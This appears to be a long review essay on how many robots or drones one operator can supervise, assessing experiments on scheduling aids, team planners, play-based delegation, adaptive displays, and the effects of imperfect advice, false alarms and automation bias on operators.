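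The drones searched a town for missing people and stopped when they detected a likely target, which the operator had to confirm. Each participant in the main test did two 20-minute searches with advice and two without. With advice, participants found 20 percent more targets and the drones scanned 26.2 percent more of the area.

The evidence for the extra targets is fairly weak. Its p-value of .04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about .08. The result for area is more convincing, since its p-value of .002 would rise only to .004 in a two-sided test.

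Much of the benefit may have come from reducing the number of requests rather than from helping people choose between them. People changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times with advice and 2.25 times without it. These settings included the drones' height and speed and the confidence level the software required to report a target. Raising that level reduces false alarms, so drones stop less often and can work longer without help, which would increase neglect time in the fan-out formula.

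Participants had all supervised six drones. In their opinion, they could manage 7.54 on average with the advice and 6.83 without it. Their workload ratings give little support for the higher number, because they were almost the same with advice (57.5) as without it (58.9). Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise concluded that advice would let operators control more robots, but they tested only teams of ten.

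In an early trial, Barr and colleagues put the software's advice and the drones' alerts in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the alerts and often missed the advice, so the researchers combined both in one list with different colours. However, the list took a few seconds to update, and operators dealt with many alerts before the software had ranked them.

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which software chooses a person to handle each robot failure. Twenty people worked in pairs, one near a nursing robot and one at a distance, and had to pause their own work to help it. The researchers compared the software's choices with random ones. The comparison is useful for workplaces where several people share the job, but the study used only one robot, so it can't show how many robots each person could supervise.

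### Larger fleets and the cost of switching

Looking several steps ahead becomes impractical as a fleet grows, because each robot adds more possible actions. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, avoided this by calculating a priority for each robot separately. If every minute of an operator's help carried a fee, helping a particular robot would be worthwhile only up to a certain fee. That fee is the robot's priority, called its Whittle index, and the operator helps the robot with the highest index.

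Adding a robot requires calculating one more set of indices rather than searching through every combination again. In numerical simulations, the method came close to the best possible schedule and did better than methods that look one or two steps ahead, but it does not guarantee the best schedule. Dahiya and colleagues did not test it with human operators, and it requires good estimates of how often robots fail with and without help.

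*When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes other methods. One schedules help in cases where the length of every task is known. Another has robots bid for assistance and takes into account what each interaction would reveal about the operator's ability. Including that information could be useful early in a shift, when the software has little data on how quickly a new operator works.

Calculating the Whittle index assumes that an operator can move to another robot without penalty. According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), Fleet-DAgger makes a similar assumption. This system sends people to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face high risks, and uses their help to train the fleet. The longer interactions in RESCU's automatic mode suggest that the assumption is wrong for people. A scheduler that ignores this penalty will move operators too often, sending them to robots that need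 help only slightly more than the one they are already helping.

How much a switch disrupts the operator probably depends on how well they already understand the next robot's situation, so a fixed penalty for each switch would be a simple but imprecise correction. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes a system that used eye tracking and behaviour to classify an operator's situation awareness as high or low, with 74 percent accuracy in a simulation with two robots. A scheduler could use this classification to delay a switch until the operator was ready, but at that accuracy about one in four classifications would be wrong.

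## Automated planners for the whole team

A planner for the whole team decides which robot does which task, in what order and by what route. The operator sets the goals, compares the resulting plans and accepts or rejects them. This changes the operator's job more than software that picks the next robot, which still leaves the operator dealing with robots one at a time.

This also changes what limits fan-out. In the original formula, the operator has to interact with each extra robot. When the operator gives goals to the whole team, an extra robot adds work mainly when it finds more targets to identify or causes more changes of plan. One person might then supervise many more robots, as long as the plans are good and quick to check.

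*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes OPS-USERS, an MIT system of this kind. One person supervises two search drones, a boat and an armed drone as they search for and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The planner is decentralized, meaning each vehicle runs its own copy, so the team can carry on if it loses contact with the operator.

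### From a new target to an accepted plan

When the boat detects a target, the operator gets an alert, classifies the target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a high, medium or low priority. The system creates a task to track the target and, if it is hostile, another to destroy it.

Software at the operator's station then works out a new plan for the team. If the plan's predicted score is at least 10 percent better than the current one's, a button flashes green. Clicking the button opens a screen with three shapes, which represent the current plan, the proposed plan and a working copy that the operator can change. More colour in a shape means the vehicles will search more ground or carry out more of the tasks at each priority.

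If the proposal leaves out a task that the operator considers important, the operator can drag it into the working copy. The software then recalculates and updates the shape. If the vehicles don't have enough time or fuel, or are needed for more important tasks, the software takes the task back out. The operator then accepts one of the new plans or keeps the old one.

When the operator accepts a plan, its list of tasks goes to the vehicles, which divide them up by auction. Each vehicle bids how much a task would raise the score of its own plan. If a task would raise one drone's score from 50 to 58 and another's from 40 to 52, they bid 8 and 12, and the second drone gets it. The vehicles exchange bids until no two have the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, planning takes less than a second. The vehicles can later swap tasks without asking the operator.

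The operator has to approve every plan, an arrangement called management by consent. A slow response from the operator does less harm here than it would if a robot were stranded, because vehicles with time to spare can keep searching. But new tasks have to wait until the operator accepts a plan that includes them.

### What a person adds to the planner

In the experiment, 31 people each supervised the four vehicles in three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. Cummings and colleagues compared nine of these people with an operator who accepted every plan unchanged and never asked for a search of a particular area. That operator's 27 sessions show roughly what the planner could do by itself.

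| Measure | Difference when people guided the planner |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = .974) |

People probably helped with searching because the vehicles planned their search routes only four waypoints ahead. A drone could search its surroundings efficiently and still neglect a promising area across the map, where the operator could create a search task. Tracking required fast calculations of where each target was heading, and the planner already tracked targets 79 to 99 percent of the time.

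With prompts every 120 seconds, the planner alone covered about as much ground as it did with a person's help. Cummings and colleagues thought this was because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait longer for approval, which left the vehicles more time to search. People still found more targets at this rate, so they were probably better than the planner at choosing where to look and when to go back.

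The 50 percent figure likely overstates what a typical operator would add, because the nine people were those who considered new plans when the software prompted them, as instructed, and they performed significantly better than the other 22. The nine changed about 30 percent of the planner's proposals, so they didn't simply obey it.

The more serious limitation is that the experiment measured only how much people improved on the planner's results, so it can't show how much the planner helps people, which determines its value as a decision aid. Suppose the planner finds 10 targets by itself and 15 with a person's help, a 50 percent improvement. The planner is an excellent aid if the same person would find only 5 targets without it, but it is hardly worth having if the person would find 14.

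None of the participants assigned tasks and routes to the vehicles themselves, so the experiment could not measure how much the planner helped. The nine operators were busy 44 percent of the time on average, well below the 70 percent threshold, so they may have been able to manage more vehicles. But that figure excludes time spent monitoring, and no one was tested with a fifth vehicle.

### Prompting for new plans more often

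OPS-USERS could typically produce a slightly better plan every ten seconds. The software compares only the plans' scores, so it would count a 1 percent improvement as better even if the operator's effort in checking the plan outweighed the gain. A larger team would probably make this problem worse, because more events would trigger replanning.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that, across all participants, rapid replanning could raise workload and lower performance. The worst combination was ignoring the software's prompts and replanning rapidly. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, note that operators were free to do this at any time.

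Frequent changes could be a result of poor performance as well as a cause, as with the delay requests in MAUVE. The people who ignored the prompts may also have differed from the others to begin with. Poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards drones, and people who played video games tended to cooperate more with the software.

Even the nine cooperative operators searched less ground with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds (p = .002), and they found fewer targets (p = .046). The evidence is mixed, because the overall tests of the prompting rate were not significant for either measure. The vehicles may have had less time to search, as they did when the planner worked alone. Overload doesn't explain the result well, because the operators were busy less than half the time and the prompting rate did not significantly change how busy they were (p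 = .080).

When Clare, Maere and Cummings let operators choose how often they were prompted to replan, most changed the rate, but the starting rate influenced their choices. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes operators as favouring particular intervals wherever they started. Both could be true if operators moved only part of the way towards a preferred rate. More replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking, so there may be no single best rate, and a designer's default could affect which part of the mission suffers.

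### Changing what the planner tries to achieve

A planner can also produce a good plan for the wrong goal. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested whether operators did better when they could change the planner's objective function, the formula it uses to score plans. Operators chose from five goals: covering ground, carrying out their search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero unless selected.

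Thirty people supervised the same mix of four vehicles. Ten had a fixed formula, ten could select one goal at a time, and ten could select any combination of goals. Each person did two 20-minute missions. In one mission, the commander's priorities changed every five minutes, for example from finding new targets to tracking known ones.

The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched or in how many targets they found, tracked and destroyed. The clearest differences were in situation awareness. Both groups with adjustable goals were better than the fixed group at updating a target's classification after receiving new information. People who could combine goals also answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could select only one (p = .013), but their advantage over the fixed group was not quite significant (p = .057).

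These tests treated each person's two missions as independent, so the p-values somewhat overstate the evidence. Clare and colleagues thought adjusting the goals had kept people more involved in the mission. People who could combine goals also felt more confident and rated their performance higher, though their results were no better.

When ordered to find new targets, people using the version that had them select one goal at a time found the most in the first five minutes. But three of these ten people destroyed a hostile target while the commander's orders still forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the version made no difference, the chance that all three would be in the same group is about 9 percent, so this could be a coincidence.

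A plausible explanation, however, is that people limited to one goal changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for those who could combine goals, and each change was another chance to make a mistake. The operator also had to approve each weapon launch, so in these three cases approval did not prevent the violation.

The way researchers score missions may partly explain the lack of improvement in the main results. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions in advance. The best plans, judged by target value and mission time, came from the version in which people couldn't adjust the planner's weights. But people were also trying to reduce risk, which those two measures didn't cover. An adjustable planner may help people pursue their own goals without raising their scores on the experimenter's measures.

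Even with adjustable goals, some people found the planner hard to direct. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." A language-model assistant might make the planner easier to direct by letting operators state their goals in ordinary sentences. Operators would still have to check whether the plan matched their request, and the time spent checking would reduce any gain in fan-out.

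### Giving groups of robots a named play

An operator can also direct a team by choosing from a list of ready-made manoeuvres, as a sports coach calls a play. In an interface called Playbook, the operator selects a play such as "patrol border", and the robots carry it out. This approach provides better evidence about decision aids because researchers have compared it with directing robots by hand.

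*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two robot teams. In the first, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload.

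The second result suggests that plays add something to manual control and that people need a way to step in when no play fits the situation. It doesn't show that people could supervise more robots. The third experiment is more useful for that question because people supervised either four or eight robots.

The study compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes in detail. They differed in what the operator could command and how many robots each command applied to. A "superplay" was a strategy for several robots, such as all-out offence or a mixture of offence and defence.

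| Type of command | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number the operator selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a point on the map | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Play | Tested | – | Tested |
| Superplay | – | Tested | Tested |
| Any of these | – | – | Tested |

The four interfaces in the last column were the flexible ones. People performed better with them than with the restricted interfaces when supervising four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight.

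An aid that raised fan-out would normally help little with a small team and more with a large one. The opposite happened here, which is evidence against the idea that more flexible delegation lets people supervise more robots. It isn't evidence against plays themselves, because most of the flexible interfaces and some of the restricted ones had plays. People reported a lower workload when plays were available than when they could only send robots to points on the map.

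The number of opponents also rose from four to eight, so people had more robots to direct and a harder game to follow. Either change could have removed the advantage. Separating their effects would require a condition with eight robots against four opponents, or four against eight.

Furukawa suspected that choosing among so many options took too much effort with eight robots, and built a simulated operator to test the idea. The simulated operator's estimated workload resembled people's ratings for most of the interfaces and was high for the most flexible one, especially with eight robots. But Furukawa had assumed that more options meant longer decisions and that larger teams needed more manual corrections. The simulation shows that these assumptions could produce the observed workload, but not that they explain why the advantage disappeared.

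### From single robots to team strategies

People sometimes start managing robots as a team even when the interface doesn't require it. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 23 people guided three robots to a series of goals. The researchers expected people to help each robot in turn, and predicted how long the task would take from measured neglect and interaction times.

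On the most complex map, people who had to steer two or three of the robots by hand finished sooner than predicted. They spread the robots across the map, sent the nearest one whenever a goal appeared, and ignored goals that were far from any robot. Formulas that assume people supervise robots one at a time may therefore underestimate what they can do with a large team, if the task lets them change strategy.

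Building such strategies into the software had mixed results. In another of the experiments, 11 people used three robots to tag three opponents. Tagging an opponent required two robots to be close to it at once. Games of Tetris interrupted the participants at random, during which they couldn't see or control the robots.

One version let the robots wander, follow opponents and free themselves when stuck, all without instructions. Another added a command to move the whole team. With this command, the robots were near an opponent less often while people were directing them, but much more often during the interruptions. Goodrich and colleagues concluded that people spent more of their time planning and that their plans worked better when they looked away.

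In terms of the fan-out formula, the team command may have lengthened neglect time while making interactions less productive. One person could supervise a larger team only if the first effect outweighed the second, and results from 11 people are too imprecise to show whether it did. A team command saves little attention if every robot then needs a new instruction. A similar version in which robots stopped and waited after each team move was less successful, and very few people used its team command.

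Another experiment tested what operators need to see when they plan for a team. Thirty people chose routes for three robots that had to cross dangerous ground and arrive together or in a set order. One display showed the routes on a map and let people change a robot's path, and the software then adjusted the others. Three simpler displays showed possible arrival times, the risk to each robot, or a graph of how risk changed with arrival time.

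People found the map harder to use than the other displays, and they chose riskier plans with it. They were faster with it only when some areas were off limits. They seem to have spent effort on the details of individual routes, which the software could have handled, when the team's timing mattered more. As with StarVis in the MAUVE experiments, showing less information helped people make better decisions.

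Automating more of the work can also make people slower to notice problems. Goodrich and colleagues asked 16 people to guide one robot through a maze while doing mental arithmetic. Without an alarm, people took longer to notice that the robot had stopped if it had been following a planned path than if they had been steering it themselves. An alarm removed the difference. A team planner may need good alarms too, because operators have less reason to watch each robot.

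None of these experiments shows how the benefit of team-level control changes with team size. The experiments with several robots always used three.

### An interface that adapts to the operator

Software can also leave the operator in charge of each robot and change the display when time is short. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested this with 30 people and six simulated aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, but whenever one entered a marked zone, the operator had to decide before it left whether its photograph contained a target.

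The adaptive version showed the seconds remaining for each aircraft and turned that aircraft's time bar and control panel red during the last five seconds. It also recommended which aircraft to deal with next, based on the time remaining, where the operator was looking and how quickly that person usually worked. For example, an operator who needed three seconds per photograph would have time for an aircraft with four seconds left but not for one with two.

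| Measure | Ordinary version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Time per photograph (s) | 3.20 | 2.93 |
| Photographs dealt with | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Correct decisions | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Computed fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All four differences were significant. Lim and colleagues calculated fan-out by dividing the time available for the photographs by the time people spent on them. Multiplying fan-out by the time per photograph gives about 9.6 seconds for both versions, so the higher fan-out reflects only that people spent about a quarter of a second less on each photograph.

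The computed limit of three aircraft is also a poor guide to how many a person can supervise. People were already dealing with over 95 percent of the photographs from six aircraft, because the aircraft didn't all need attention at once.

Practice may account for some of the gain. Lim and colleagues say that people used the two versions in random order, but they describe a procedure in which the ordinary version came first. If everyone used the ordinary version first, they had ten more minutes of experience when they started the adaptive one.

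The evidence for a lower workload is also mixed. People's pupils were slightly smaller with the adaptive version, which fits a lighter load, but their eyes moved faster, although the researchers had predicted slower movement. Blinking and the share of time spent looking steadily at one place did not change significantly.

Participants rated the changing panel colours as the most helpful addition and rated the aircraft recommendations much lower. The colours depended only on the time remaining, so much of the benefit may have come from a clear deadline warning, which needs no eye tracker.

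## What happens when the aid is wrong

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' search task, people followed over 95 percent of the software's advice. This helped them because the advice was usually good, but someone who follows advice that readily would also follow most bad advice.

### Relying on an aid too much or too little

An operator who relies too much on an aid may act on wrong advice, for example by sending a drone to attack a target that isn't there. The operator may also miss something the aid fails to report, such as a stopped robot whose alarm never sounds. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to go along with software too readily. The opposite error is to ignore correct advice, which researchers call disuse.

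Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, give a simple rule for when to overrule an aid:

Overrule if P(own decision is correct) > P(aid's decision is correct)

Suppose the aid is right 95 percent of the time and the operator, working alone, is right 80 percent of the time. The operator should normally accept the aid's advice. But these are averages, and the operator may know something about a particular case, such as that the vehicle marked as hostile is a school bus. The operator should then overrule the aid, but may be too busy to look at the vehicle and notice the mistake.

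People also judge their own accuracy poorly and often overestimate it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which 84 percent of participants tended to underuse a target-detection aid even though they knew it performed better than they did, apparently because they wanted to keep control of the decision.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that changing when people saw an aid's advice could turn disuse into over-reliance. People who decided before seeing the advice tended to stick with their own answer, even when it was worse. People who saw the advice together with the scene tended to accept it too readily. Both groups were probably saving effort, the first by not reconsidering a decision and the second by not making one from scratch. Making robot operators decide first would save them no time, so most of their aids show the advice immediately, which encourages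 over-reliance.

More robots may strengthen this tendency. The same review cites research by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people relied too much on automation when they had several tasks, but not when they had only one. Manzey and colleagues found that a fault-diagnosis aid improved overall performance in a simulated control task with several jobs, but about half the participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong.

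*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* describes a similar problem among people supervising combat drones. Dunlap and colleagues tested teams of four, six and eight drones that proposed plans for the operator to accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually correct, and operators got used to accepting them without always checking them. At higher levels of automation, operators destroyed more things that were not targets. The final design limited the team to four drones.

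The same paper describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system, working under management by exception, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto an attack. Automation bias may have contributed, but the displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. Even an operator who doubted the system might have had no good way to check it in 15 seconds. In the MAUVE simulator, too, a veto did not stop every strike on a cancelled target.

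### How errors multiply with team size

An aid that is right 95 percent of the time sounds dependable. Suppose each robot prompts 12 recommendations an hour, and the operator catches a smaller share of the bad ones as the team grows. The shares in this example are invented:

| Robots | Recommendations per hour | Time for each (s) | Wrong recommendations per hour | Share caught | Wrong actions per hour |
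|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 75 | 2.4 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 96 | 37.5 | 4.8 | 65% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 192 | 18.75 | 9.6 | 50% | 4.8 |

When an operator goes from supervising four robots to 16, the aid makes four times as many wrong recommendations, but wrong actions increase tenfold because the operator has less time to check each recommendation. With 16 robots, the aid would have to be right 98.75 percent of the time to keep wrong recommendations at the four-robot rate of 2.4 an hour.

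The fan-out formula leaves out errors, so an operator who accepts everything the aid recommends will appear to have the highest fan-out. That may be a fair way to score the operator if a wrong action means photographing a wall twice, but it clearly isn't if a wrong action means launching a missile.

### An experiment that varied accuracy and team size

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) varied both the decision aid and the number of drones, as a test of fan-out should. In their simulator, people attacked targets with one, two or four drones, working manually, under management by consent or under management by exception. The software's decisions were right either 95 or 100 percent of the time.

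According to Chen and colleagues, people destroyed the most targets per missile fired under management by consent, and their drones took the least damage. They also had the best situation awareness under this arrangement. Manual control came next and management by exception last.

Awareness fell under all three arrangements as the number of drones rose, but it fell most under manual control. The awareness benefit of management by consent therefore grew with team size, as would be expected if an aid raises fan-out. The workload benefit also grew, with people getting more relief on complex tasks the more the software did. Chen and colleagues report interactions for awareness, workload and trust, but mention none for targets destroyed or damage taken. The experiment suggests that management by consent helps people keep track of more drones, but it doesn't show that the advantage in mission results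 grew with team size.

*Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations* (Coovert, Prewett and colleagues, 2010) reports some less encouraging results. Targeting was most accurate with two drones, and people with four reported the highest workload. People with one drone made the fewest mistakes in rejecting the software's errors, which supports the falling catch rate in the invented example. But at 95 percent accuracy the software made only one error in 20 decisions, so each person probably saw few errors, and any measure of how well people caught them would be imprecise.

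Even a 5 percent error rate changed how people worked. They reported a higher workload under consent than under exception because they double-checked the software before agreeing. This checking probably helps explain why consent gave better results, but it also lengthens every interaction, including the 19 out of 20 when the software was right.

When the software was always right, people under management by consent trusted it more as they supervised more drones. When it was right 95 percent of the time, trust fell with more drones under both management by consent and management by exception. One possible reason is that a person supervising four drones sees more recommendations, and so more mistakes, than a person supervising one, even though the error rate is the same.

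A 2004 follow-up by Ruff and colleagues, with two or four drones, complicates the case for consent. The software now proposed new routes and identified targets. People made little use of the automation in any condition, and only slightly more when time was short. They did not perform significantly better under consent than under exception. Workload rose with time pressure under exception but stayed about the same under consent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

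*Automation Architecture* cites both experiments as evidence that consent is superior, but Chen and colleagues' fuller account supports that only for the first. In Coovert and colleagues' summary of the follow-up, performance was better on every measure with two drones than with four, and the automation's reliability mattered more than who made the final decision. A designer with a limited budget might improve performance more by making the advice more reliable than by refining how operators approve it.

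### False alarms and missed problems

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes an aid makes. Designers can adjust the threshold on most alarms. With a lower threshold, an alarm misses fewer faults but produces more false alarms.

Suppose ten robots develop faults in an hour. A sensitive alarm reports all ten and adds ten false alarms. If each false alarm takes 20 seconds to dismiss, the operator loses 200 seconds. A less sensitive alarm reports five of the faults and gives no false alarms. But the operator can no longer assume that a robot is working when there is no alarm, and has to go back to checking all of them, which takes longer the more robots there are.

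Researchers describe the two effects as a loss of compliance and a loss of reliance. Compliance means responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In early experiments by Dixon and Wickens, false alarms reduced compliance, missed faults reduced reliance, and the two effects seemed largely independent. But in a later experiment, false alarms did more harm than missed faults to the task the alarm was meant to help with, and at least as much harm to the speed and accuracy of people's other work. The researchers thought that people who had dealt with many false alarms lost trust in the whole system, even when no alarm was sounding.

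Levinthal and Wickens tested imperfect aids with people supervising two or four simulated drones. Some people had no aid, some had one that was 90 percent reliable, and others had one that was 60 percent reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. Coovert and colleagues report that the aid with frequent false alarms did the most harm. Across the studies they reviewed, they found that a higher workload nearly always magnified the harm from imperfect aids, citing this experiment as an example.

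This is the opposite of what an aid must do to raise fan-out. An alarm that is only annoying when an operator supervises two drones could be worse than no alarm when the operator supervises four, and a test with only two drones would not reveal the problem.

In a review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon found that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than none. That figure is a useful warning for designers, but it can't be a fixed limit, because the break-even point must depend on how long a false alarm takes to dismiss and how much damage an unreported fault does. A 60 percent reliable alarm might be worth having if the operator can dismiss a false alarm at a glance and a missed fault would destroy the robot.

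Some unneeded alarms are harmless. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lees and Lee in which alarms that were legitimate but required no action increased people's trust and made them more likely to respond to later alarms, presumably because they could see why the alarms had sounded. A robot that calls for help and then frees itself may therefore do less damage to trust than one that reports a fault it never had.

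Wrong advice can also draw attention away from problems the aid doesn't mention. In a targeting simulation by Yeh and Wickens, which Coovert and colleagues summarize, software marked some of the targets. When the marks were right only 75 percent of the time, people reported more false targets and the overall benefit of the marks disappeared. People looking at a marked target also overlooked other targets. Similarly, an operator supervising a large team of robots could overlook some while busy with those that a planner or alarm panel highlights.

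### Imperfect advice from RoboLeader

The US Army Research Laboratory studied these errors with RoboLeader, software that coordinates a team of ground robots and proposes changes to their routes as the mission develops. In Chen, Barnes and Kenny's *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, people used RoboLeader to supervise four robots while also looking for targets, answering messages and monitoring gauges. RoboLeader was prone either to false alarms or to misses, and either 60 or 90 percent reliable. The researchers also varied how visually crowded the scene was.

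The type of error affected target detection, route changes and situation awareness, all of which require people to scan the displays. This fits the distinction between compliance and reliance. A false alarm makes people look at a route that needs no change, while the possibility of a miss means they have to check routes themselves. Both leave them less time to look for targets.

People with better spatial ability did better at finding targets and changing routes, the two tasks that required the most scanning. Attentional control, meaning how well people think they can focus and shift their attention, affected performance on the messages and gauges more than on the main tasks. An operator with poor attentional control might therefore seem to cope if an employer looked only at how many targets they found.

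In an earlier military simulation by Chen and Terrence, false alarms hurt performance more among people with high attentional control, who stopped using the aid, while misses hurt it more among people with low attentional control, who assumed nothing was wrong when the aid gave no alert. Chen and colleagues link this to older findings that people tend to work manually when they have more confidence in themselves than in the software, and to use the software when the reverse is true.

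If this result holds for robot teams, no single alarm threshold will suit everyone. A designer could let each operator adjust the threshold, but people may not choose well. Those who trust an aid too much are unlikely to notice the faults it misses, so they have little reason to make it more sensitive.

### When robots don't report their faults

The alarm and queue experiments at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon mostly assumed that robots report every fault. Chien and colleagues dropped that assumption in an experiment with 48 people, each supervising six robots for 15 minutes. Half the participants saw all the alarms at once, and half had a shortest-first forced queue. Within each group, the robots reported 90 percent of their faults to half the participants and only 50 percent to the rest. The researchers told everyone that the alarms were not perfectly reliable. All the alarms that appeared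 were genuine, so the experiment tested the effect of missed faults, not false alarms.

Finding victims was again the main task, and fixing robots came second:

| Measure | 90% of faults reported, compared with 50% | All alarms, compared with the forced queue |
|---|---|---|
| Victims that came into view | More (p = .032) | More (p = .024) |
| Share of those victims marked | Smaller (p = .019) | No difference reported |
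| Faults fixed | More (p = .018) | No difference reported |
| Distance covered | Greater (no p-value given) | Marginally greater (p = .099) |

As expected, better reporting improved repairs, so more robots kept moving and more victims appeared on camera. But people marked a smaller share of those victims. Chien and colleagues thought that the steady alarms drew people away from the main task and into fixing robots. When half the faults went unreported, people had fewer requests to answer and spent more time on the cameras, where they could also spot victims. They did select robots from the camera pictures more often when reporting was poor, particularly if they had the full list of alarms (p = .043 for that group).

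Some of the difference could come from how many victims appeared. Someone who marks 15 victims has found 60 percent of the total if 25 appear and 50 percent if 30 do, without having searched any worse, so the result doesn't show that a less reliable alarm is better for finding victims. It does show that fixing more robots doesn't automatically improve the search, which the group had also found in earlier experiments with accurate reports.

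The reliability of the reports mattered mainly to people who saw all the alarms. With more reliable reports, they fixed more robots (p = .055) but marked a smaller share of victims (p = .051), though neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for significance. The forced-queue group's results were similar at both levels of reliability. Chien and colleagues interpreted this as stable performance regardless of how reliable the reports were, and considered it a strength of the forced queue.

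Another explanation is that people with the forced queue paid it little attention and worked mostly from the cameras, so they did about equally well whether the alarms were good or bad. They selected robots from the queue far less often than people with the full list did (p < .001), though part of that gap was inevitable because the queue showed only one robot at a time. Each of the four groups also had only about 12 people, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that reliability had no effect.

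The statistical model that Chien and colleagues fitted to people's mouse clicks supports the idea that people with the forced queue ignored it. The model assumes that a person moves between a few hidden mental states, each of which makes some actions more likely than others. When reporting was good, people who saw all the alarms typically picked a robot from the list, drove it past the problem, switched it back to automatic and returned to the list. When reporting was poor, they returned to the cameras more often. People with the forced queue worked from the cameras whether reporting was good or poor, and the model had no state in which they mainly used the queue.

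The researchers describe these states as people's intentions, but clicks alone can't establish what people intended. Each state mostly represents a single action, such as selecting a camera picture, so the model is closer to a summary of what people usually did next. Still, the sequences show that people with the full list noticed the poor reporting and adapted to it.

People who saw all the alarms with good reporting had the heaviest workload, significantly heavier than people who used the forced queue with equally good reporting (p = .010). With poor reporting, the two displays were about equally demanding. Improving a fleet's fault sensors may therefore make operators feel busier, at least when the display lists every alarm.

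In their first report on the experiment, in 2012, Chien and colleagues concluded that the two displays performed equally well. In the later analysis, more victims came into view with the full list, and workload was lower with the forced queue when reporting was good. Every group had alarms, so the experiment can't show whether reporting half the faults is better than reporting none. It also didn't vary the number of robots, and checking the cameras for unreported faults would probably stop working in a much larger team.

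### Good plans that go out of date

Advice can also be right when the operator accepts it and become wrong later. Muthard and Wickens studied pilots who followed a flight plan while conditions changed. Chen and colleagues report that the pilots noticed only about 30 percent of the changes that should have led them to revise the plan. The pilots were more likely to continue with an outdated plan if they had an unreliable aid than if they had none. In a study by Mumaw and colleagues, pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected changes in what their automation was doing.

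These were trained pilots monitoring a single aircraft. An operator who has accepted a plan for eight robots has more assumptions to keep track of and less time for each. A team planner can help by recalculating whenever something changes, as OPS-USERS did, but only if the software receives data about the change. If a road closes and no sensor reports it, the planner will keep recommending the same route with the same predicted score.

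Operators may also have to take over when an aid fails completely. Coovert and colleagues describe an experiment with five levels of automation, in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had kept more control did best because they understood the situation better. A fleet that one operator can supervise while the planner works could therefore be too large for that operator when it fails.

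### Helping operators recognize bad advice

Explaining each recommendation can help an operator catch a mistake, but only if the explanation mentions the mistaken assumption and the operator has some way of knowing that it is mistaken. An operator who knows that the software chose a route because it assumes a bridge is open can reject the route after hearing that the bridge has closed. Without the reason, the operator can only guess whether the closure affects the route. But if a fuel sensor is faulty, showing the fuel reading won't help an operator who can't check it against something else.

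Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. In this invented example, an aid makes 20 recommendations, of which 15 are right and five are wrong:

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 15 |
| Explanation that mainly builds trust | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 16 |
| Explanation that reveals weak assumptions | 13 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 18 |

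The trust-building explanation increases the total number of correct decisions but makes people worse at catching the aid's errors. It would look like a success if researchers reported only the total, or only how much people trusted the aid. Researchers testing explanations therefore need to report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

They also need to measure response time and workload. If an operator spends five seconds reading each explanation, 96 recommendations an hour, as with the eight robots in the earlier example, take eight minutes of reading. With 16 robots, it would take 16 minutes. An operator might do better with explanations only for decisions that are risky or that the software rates as uncertain.

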